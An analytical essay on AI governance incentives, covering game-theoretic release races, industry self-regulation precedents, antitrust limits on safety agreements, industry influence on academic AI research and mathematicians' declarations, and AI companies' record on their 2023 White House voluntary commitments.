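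The trust therefore protects Anthropic from outside shareholders better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, which reduces their personal interest in the share price. But each would still keep at least $4 billion, and a higher share price would also mean more money for the charities they give to.

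OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. The company reorganised in October 2025 under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. When the new structure began, however, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were supposed to supervise.

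Both structures let directors choose caution without breaking their duties to investors. Neither protects the company from a rival that releases first.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model nearly ready and can either test it for longer or rush it out. The payoffs in the table are invented and stand for whatever the companies value, such as profit. Company A's payoff comes first.

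| | B tests longer | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests longer, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by testing and 4 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, so rushing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had tested longer.

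A company that rushes may face a penalty, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers. Without a penalty, rushing gains it 2 whether its rival tests or rushes, so an expected penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice in both cases. With an expected penalty of 3, for instance, rushing alone yields 5 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 from testing. If both companies rush, each gets 1, which is less than the 2 from testing alone.

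The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and it must exceed 2 to stop the companies from rushing. A fine of 10 therefore works only if the chance of detection is above 20%. At 15%, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both companies still rush. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 20. A government that can't tell whether a company skipped its tests needs enormous fines, which the companies may be unable to pay.

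The game leaves out repeated play. Suppose the companies release one model after another, and each tests until the other rushes, then rushes forever. The first company to rush gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 4 instead of 6. If a company gives each round *d* times the weight of the one before, the future loss comes to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the immediate gain when *d* is one half or more. Two patient companies can therefore keep testing without any law, provided each can see what the other is doing.

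Companies find it harder to be patient if one round of competition might decide the winner. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on models that help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals without such models. A developer that believes this will give little weight to later rounds.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Suppose each rushed model causes an expected loss of 5 to other people. When both companies rush, they earn 8 together and everyone else loses 10, but the companies' payoffs don't include that loss. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes a similar gap in the prospectus, which has little on the risks to the rest of the public. Outsiders can also lose from delay, for example when a useful medical model arrives late, so longer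 testing isn't always better for them.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were working at or with OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead developers to invest too little in safety. They identify five conditions that make cooperation easier, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they gain more from joint caution (the 6), lose less when a rival betrays them (the 2), gain less from betraying a rival (the 8), and suffer more when everyone rushes (the 4). The fifth is trust that the other side will cooperate.

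This is more useful than calling AI a race, because different measures change different numbers. Shared research can raise the 6, and outside inspection can build trust. OpenAI's charter makes losing less damaging. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building highly capable AI first, it will stop competing and help that project. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified at the time when it had the most to lose.

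### Just enough to forestall a law

Companies may also accept a cost now to avoid a larger one from legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this motive. Firms first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If it does, lobbying by both sides determines how strict the law is. Firms that look ahead will reduce pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile for the public.

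The harder it is for the public to organise, the less firms have to offer to prevent a campaign for regulation. As a simplified example, suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. Voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6 to the public would prevent the campaign, and firms would avoid the rest of what the law would have required. If campaigning cost 7, measures worth slightly more than 3 would be enough.

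Maxwell and colleagues also looked at releases of toxic chemicals in US states. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the theory predicts if membership makes a law more likely, though these states may differ in other ways. The paper sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves both firms and the public better off than an expensive political fight would.

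That holds only if the public knows how well the voluntary measures work. People can measure a chemical release, at least roughly, but they can seldom tell whether a developer's safety tests would have caught a dangerous model. If an impressive document reassures the public as much as an effective safeguard does, a company can forestall a law with whichever costs less. The theory also suggests that companies will be less cautious voluntarily when the threat of legislation weakens.

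### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied test of self-regulation. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical manufacturers' association later required its members to follow codes of conduct on pollution and safety. In its early years the programme had no outside inspection and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

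King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the industry's Responsible Care program with non-members. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. Poor performers gain the most from a respectable label, and without penalties they can keep it while changing little.

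Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and found in 2013 that the members' plants had higher toxic emissions but fewer accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while emissions mostly harm other people. AI companies may likewise work harder to prevent failures that hurt their customers than failures that hurt strangers.

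American nuclear operators did better. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and every operator joined. INPO sends experts to inspect each plant about every two years and gives it a grade. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor per year by the late 1990s.

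INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. But events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that INPO's criticism had an effect. The commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and senior executives left.

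In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his account of this story, Joseph Rees emphasised that another serious accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power across the country. Chemical firms had a shared reputation too, but INPO also had inspections, a financial penalty, and the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Its members also seldom competed directly. Most utilities had a local monopoly and could recover approved costs from their customers, so an operator lost little by sharing a safety lesson. In terms of the game, an operator gained hardly any advantage by rushing alone.

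Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. It has few leading companies, and Anthropic's warning about an incident at any developer closely resembles the nuclear operators' fear. But AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Chinese and open-weight developers could stay outside an American body, and a company that left it could still sell its models. An AI version of INPO without a regulator to back it would probably look more like early Responsible Care.

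### The case for letting companies lead

The strongest optimistic argument is that the profit motive can lead companies to act well, even if they aren't kind. Leung, then a governance researcher at Oxford, made this argument in a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). Leung argued that governments are poorly equipped to lead while the rules are taking shape, that AI companies are better placed, and that companies have reasons to lead in the public interest.

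Leung points out that legislation treats a technology as fixed while AI keeps changing. Officials without technical knowledge tend either to ban things out of fear or to act too late. Developers see new capabilities first and employ people who understand them. They also work across borders, while a government's authority mostly ends at its own border.

Caution can serve a company's own interests. Bad regulation is expensive, so a company benefits from adopting the precautions a sensible regulator would want before the government imposes clumsier ones. Public anger drives away customers and staff. A company that plans for the long term also needs functioning markets and stable societies. Leung cites makers of synthetic DNA, who voluntarily began screening orders for dangerous sequences a few years before the US government made screening its policy.

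Much of this has held up. When OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses, developers knew something important before officials did. Leung proposes that companies lead at first, with public involvement and accountability, and doesn't claim that they are enough on their own. They can't pass laws, other organisations have to monitor them, and their interests can diverge from the public's.

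The DNA example also shows the limits of voluntary leadership. The US policy that followed in 2010 was guidance, which companies could ignore. The firms in the main industry group say they hold about 80% of the market, an impressive share for a voluntary scheme, but someone trying to make a pathogen needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Frontier AI has the same weakness whenever one careless developer can cause the harm that the others are trying to prevent.

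Leung's claim about incentives holds only if the threat of regulation is believable, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, and the public can see what companies do. Leung also appeals to the need all companies have for a stable world, but that need may not make them cautious, because each may reason that its own caution would change little if a rival carried on. When asked about Google's decision to stay out of military AI work that Microsoft was willing to do, Leung replied that some companies care about such questions and others don't, and "they can get away with it".

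Just Security's essay on the tragedy of AI governance argues that the largest companies call for regulation partly in the hope of friendly rules that raise their competitors' costs. That possibility doesn't refute Leung, since a self-interested proposal can still be good. But it is a reason to let companies draft early standards while giving someone else the power to reject them.

### Safety agreements and antitrust law

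The two companies could escape the game by agreeing to test longer. But if "tests longer" is replaced with "charges a high price" and "rushes" with "undercuts", the same table describes a price-fixing cartel. Antitrust law exists to break up such agreements, because rivals who stop competing usually gain at their customers' expense.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how US antitrust law might apply. A joint pause could count as a restriction of output, since customers would get fewer products or get them later. Agreeing that one company will stay out of a risky field could look like dividing up the market, and sharing detailed development plans could help rivals coordinate commercially. Companies that break the law face lawsuits for three times the damage, and in the worst cases executives can go to prison.

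Good intentions may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A court today might treat a narrow agreement about a dangerous AI capability differently, but a company's lawyers couldn't be sure of that when advising it.

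Felstead mainly argues that uncertainty can deter cooperation even where the law would allow it. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination they would permit. The same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance.

Legal risk deters only some cooperation between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share some safety information. Sharing a test method or an accident report carries fairly little legal risk, because companies can still compete on everything else. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier, but it would also do the most to change developers' incentives. A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs such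 an agreement, which is the kind its lawyers are most likely to discourage.

Felstead suggests clearer guidance and legal protection for approved forms of cooperation, modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. A blanket antitrust exemption would be risky because companies could use it to protect profits in the name of safety. The government could instead set a testing period, so that companies follow a common rule rather than a private agreement. American finance uses a middle option, supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body enforces binding rules under a government agency's control. Courts have often shielded conduct within that system from antitrust suits.

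## How do the interests of universities and researchers shape AI governance?

Unlike companies, professors don't lose revenue when a model is released late, but their careers depend on publications, citations, grants, colleagues' respect and, increasingly in AI, access to models and computing power. These rewards affect which risks researchers study, what they release and how strongly they warn about it. Companies now supply many of these rewards, so commercial interests can influence even academics who have never worked for a company.

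### What researchers gain and lose

Hiring committees count papers, and AI conferences have frequent deadlines, so researchers favour questions they can answer in a few months. A new method that beats the best score on a benchmark is easier to publish than a repeat of someone else's safety test. Regulators need these repeats because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. But repeating a test does little for a young researcher's career.

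Citations draw researchers towards what their colleagues already use. In a model the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2011, researchers can either develop the dominant technology or maintain an alternative. They have strong reasons to choose the dominant one even when society would benefit from the alternative, because those who preserve variety capture little of its value.

A lack of computing power also limits what academics can study. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. A poorly equipped group can study a small open-weight model or query a closed one through its API, but it can't test a safety method while training a frontier model. The US government began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024 to help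 such groups. But companies provided much of what the pilot offered, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft.

Only the developer can offer early access to a model. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Cambridge mathematician Gowers (2026) discloses ties to OpenAI in unusual detail. Gowers has contacts at the company, uses its most expensive models free and has seen some new ones a few days early, but has never taken money from it. This arrangement doesn't require Gowers to be polite about OpenAI, but a company can stop giving a critic early access without explaining why.

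University researchers can publish warnings more freely than company researchers because their employers rarely vet their papers. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's work on AI ethics, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Google objected to its publication. Gebru left that December. Google said she had resigned, while she said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, but Bender faced no such penalty. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) cites the episode as a sign that companies have strong reasons to play down the weaknesses of deep learning.

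Some professors work for a university and a company at the same time. Yann LeCun kept a chair at New York University while leading AI research at Meta, and Geoffrey Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto in the decade after 2013. Such posts give academics data and computing power that a university can't afford, but they can also make academics less willing to speak freely. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, although he added that the company had acted responsibly. If a scientist that famous felt some restraint, a junior researcher with a company fellowship probably feels more.

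### How far company money reaches

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of the people, computing power and papers in the field. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. The share of leading conference papers with at least one company author rose more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

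These figures describe the field before ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index, 70.7% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2022 and 20.0% stayed in academia. In 2011 the two shares were nearly equal, at about 41% each. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's share was already about 70% in 2020, so it seems to have levelled off just before the boom. Industry's dominance in building models has not weakened since, as the counts for 2025 show.

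Researchers can be tied to companies through funding as well as employment. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for funders. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022, compared with 10% for companies.

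In the same period, 12% of company-funded papers reached the study's threshold for high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no stated funder. Company-funded papers were also somewhat more likely to cite one another and to cite recent work. Some of these differences may arise because companies look for strong researchers on popular subjects to fund.

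The funding shares are minimums, because authors don't always acknowledge donated computing power or an old grant. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, because the database didn't include it. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the decline after 2020 could mean companies had begun publishing through their own channels.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Its count seems to include papers by company employees as well as those that companies funded.

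*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, uses the broadest definition of industry ties. It compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's, and examines the careers of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. According to a summary in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. That definition includes even a student fellowship from 15 years earlier. The four elite universities aren't typical, but they are the ones governments tend to consult.

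Readers can account for an author's industry ties only if they know about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors did not disclose their positions at for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies that future regulation might affect. A quick search would have turned up these positions, but a legislator's assistant with many articles to read may not have looked.

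### Has industry narrowed the subject?

Klinger and colleagues tested whether company involvement is associated with less varied research. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints in a public archive, up to August 2020. A program grouped the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, such as recommendation systems or medical scans. They measured variety by how evenly the papers were spread across topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

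The variety of papers rose quickly after 2012 on most of these measures and stopped rising around 2017, even though the number of papers kept growing. The researchers repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less varied on every measure.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The study estimated the difference between companies and other institutions in 18 ways, using data on 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020. Fifteen estimates suggest less variety at companies, but only five are clearly distinguishable from chance. The group with the least varied research included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. The data can't show whether company money narrowed the leading universities' research or whether these universities compete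 for the same prizes as the companies.

Companies' AI research concentrated on recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of chips, while universities did relatively more work on health, law and ethics. A government that wants to know how AI affects patients or defendants therefore can't rely on companies for that research. But companies also did relatively more work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, so their interests don't exclude safety. Since 2020 much of the field has turned to large language models, so the present balance may be quite different.

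### Rules that researchers set for one another

AI researchers want to publish at the same few conferences, which gives the organisers power over them. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The organisers said they would not reject a paper because of its statement alone, so researchers risked little by writing a careless one.

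The AI conference NeurIPS required researchers to include a statement of their work's possible consequences in each paper, but replaced it with a checklist in 2021. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* (2021), by Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, analysed a sample of 300 statements and found wide differences in how specific they were and how researchers weighed harms against benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, collected the statements from all the conference's papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Neither study could show whether writing the statements changed what anyone built. It probably changed little, because researchers wrote them after the research was finished.

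Stanford's Ethics and Society Review intervened earlier, by requiring researchers to discuss a project's social risks with a panel before they could receive certain grants. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of researchers surveyed afterwards said the process had influenced their project's design. These are self-reports from people who needed the panel's approval, but they are better evidence of an effect than the conference statements provide.

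Ordinary university review boards have the narrower job of protecting the people who take part in a study. Under US federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge it produces. A board can therefore ask whether volunteers agreed to talk to a chatbot, but not whether the published method will help fraudsters.

A university ethics board may lack the power to enforce even consent. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to see whether they changed people's minds. An ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the researchers decided not to publish. Losing the publication was a penalty, but it came after they had already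 experimented on people who had never agreed to take part.

Academic norms also favour openness. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge for access. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Many academics objected that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

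Openness is a scientific value, but it also serves researchers' careers. Researchers who release code gain users and citations, and those who withhold a dangerous result may see a rival publish it. Computer security researchers usually compromise by waiting until a flaw is fixed and then publishing for full credit. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn that this may not work as well in AI. The public's tendency to believe convincing fakes, for example, would take much longer to correct than a software flaw, which a company can patch in weeks.

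### The mathematicians' declarations

In 2026 mathematicians tried to set norms for AI companies as well as for themselves. About 60 mathematicians and other scholars met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

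The Leiden Declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for their results and give credit only to humans. It says that companies should meet the same standards when they work with mathematicians, and that a press release can't replace peer review. It also calls for stronger regulation, publicly funded computing power, and research laboratories that are financially independent of industry.

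Mathematicians have an interest in the rule about credit, since their jobs and prizes depend on who proved what. The rule also has a public purpose, because somebody has to answer for errors and a model can't. Mathematicians' interests and the public's are harder to reconcile on training data. The declaration calls for authors to be able to exclude their work, which would protect their claim to their ideas but could also make AI tools worse for other researchers.

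On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. The announcement led to a dispute over credit, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just released AI-assisted work on related equations. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of hearing about this research and copying its unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had access to the pair's work.

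Buckmaster had also discussed the problem with chatbots, including OpenAI's. OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymised data from mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider's reporting. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if no employee read the conversations but a model trained on some of them. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* recounts Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI employees asked him at a meeting why he would ruin his career. Whatever happened in this case, researchers who use a company's model for unpublished work may be sharing their ideas with a competitor.

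On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that companies harm the discipline by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). The medallists wrote it within a week. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of them, Terence Tao, acknowledged they had no time for the wide consultation that went into the Leiden text.

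Tao's position had changed quickly. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier and later called it "that infamous advertisement". Michael Harris, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, had already complained about relying on one person as the voice of mathematics, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Companies can get a famous scientist's approval, which benefits them greatly, without the profession's consent.

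Critics noted that the medallists were defending a system that had rewarded them. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* suggests they may have been "talking their own book". Proofs and Prompts published two responses. In one, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of papers for decades. Doğan argues that it would be odd to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In the other, Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, expects mathematicians to adapt as they did to earlier tools.

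Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign for a different reason. Many mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems and value understanding mainly because it helps them do so, and the declaration could imply that their motives are wrong. If mathematicians disagree about the purpose of their own subject, a company can't simply align itself with "the goals of the mathematical community".

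The declarations are not binding, but the wider protest changed some of the companies' conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised $2 million in AI credits for a student "math hackathon" at the California Institute of Technology. Current and former mathematicians there published an open letter against it on 9 September, and OpenAI dropped its sponsorship the next day. After consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results in October with procedures for review and citation, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026).

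Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI results and develop shared standards. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the foundation will choose the recipients. Critics of OpenAI therefore don't have to ask the company for a grant. The companies still benefit, because some of the money will pay mathematicians to explain and build on results that OpenAI has published.

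Mathematicians have leverage mainly because companies want them to recognise a result as important. They have less power over whether people accept it as correct, because a company can check a proof with a program such as Lean.

### Academics as judges and advisers

Governments and journalists rely on academics to assess AI companies, partly because academics seem independent. But academics can have close ties to those companies. The steering committee of Stanford's 2025 AI Index included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The index has still published findings unwelcome to both companies, and its 2026 edition names them among those that disclose less about their largest models. If company members do influence an index, they probably affect the choice of what to measure more than the wording, and that influence is harder for readers to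 notice.

Academics have also helped write rules. The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could meet their legal duties, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who had helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index. About 1,000 participants could comment, and the developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The final text appeared in July 2025. Drafting a code gives researchers far more influence than another paper would, but it may also give them a reason to compromise, because a voluntary code achieves little if no company signs it.

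Evaluation makes researchers more directly dependent on AI companies. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a difficult benchmark. OpenAI had funded the project and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI was already advertising a high score. Some contributors had not known that OpenAI was funding their work. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems.

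Chatbot Arena, which began at Berkeley, ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one can raise its rank partly by luck. The organisers of a ranking need companies to supply models, so they have a reason to offer terms that suit those companies. Cohere had its own interest in exposing a competitor's practice, but that doesn't make the count wrong.

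Some academics have responded by excluding people with company ties. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the risk AI poses to humanity's survival. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) says that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, but that mathematicians can see the danger independently. Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because of past collaborations with industry. The rule made the warning more credible, but it also excluded someone with first-hand knowledge of the companies' systems.

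### What would prove bias?

Company funding doesn't by itself show that a researcher's conclusions are wrong. Companies may choose researchers who already agree with them, or who are simply good. Governments also fund research for their own purposes, including military ones. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* takes no position on whether such ties are harmful. It cites studies from other fields in which research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. Tao signed a declaration against the companies' methods despite his ties to OpenAI.

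Research on tobacco provides an example of stronger evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with only ten of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero accounted for the articles' quality and other features. All the reviews addressed the same question, so differences in subject matter couldn't explain the result.

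The AI studies by Gnewuch and Ruas, Klinger and colleagues, and Abdalla and Abdalla count ties, topics and citations. These counts are good evidence that companies influence what researchers work on and whose work gets noticed. But the studies don't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, so they provide little evidence about whether funded researchers give more favourable answers. Someone could test this by collecting papers on one disputed question, such as whether open-weight models make cyberattacks more common, and having readers who don't know the funders classify the conclusions.

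Even a clear difference could mean only that companies choose researchers who are already friendly to them, without changing anyone's mind. A better test would compare what applicants published after narrowly winning or narrowly missing a company grant. It would also have to count projects that researchers abandoned or never submitted, since a bias towards silence wouldn't show up in published papers. Companies have the ranked lists of applicants that such a study needs, but little reason to share them.

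## Have companies kept the promises they made to governments?

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust to the Biden White House. Voluntary commitments are public promises to do things that no law requires. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

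The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commits the companies to:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous or harmful behaviour, with outside experts as well as staff;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
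- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about the technology.

### What the wording left open

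Where the July 2023 promises concerned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" refers to July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model since. If it refers to the time of each release, a company that stays slightly behind the leader can keep releasing models that the promises don't cover. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares a new model with the company's own best one. That covers new flagship models from companies behind the leader, but still leaves out smaller, cheaper models that may have far more users. It also added qualifiers, so companies had to test for a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons, only "where relevant" to the model's capabilities and use.

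The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They didn't specify whose regulations, so a signatory could argue that its promises have already expired because of the EU's AI Act. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody revoked the promises. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 is a separate document.

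A bigger gap is what happens after a test. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish its weights. A company could therefore find a dangerous capability, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its word. The watermarking promise also left out text, which is most of what chatbots produce.

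### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the text, and applied all 30 to each of the 16 companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

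OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The most reliable figure for the average score is the 53.3% in the published paper's results section, because it matches the individual scores (256 points out of 480). The paper's abstract gives 54% and the journal's web page gives 52%. Some of the discrepancy comes from Palantir, which doesn't build frontier models. The full table of scores gives it three automatic points for protecting model weights, but the published list of company totals seems to leave those points out.

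| Promise | Questions | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar labels | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 |

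Wang and colleagues calculated the averages. The figure for weight security excludes the points Palantir received automatically, which would raise it to 23%. Without those points, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise.

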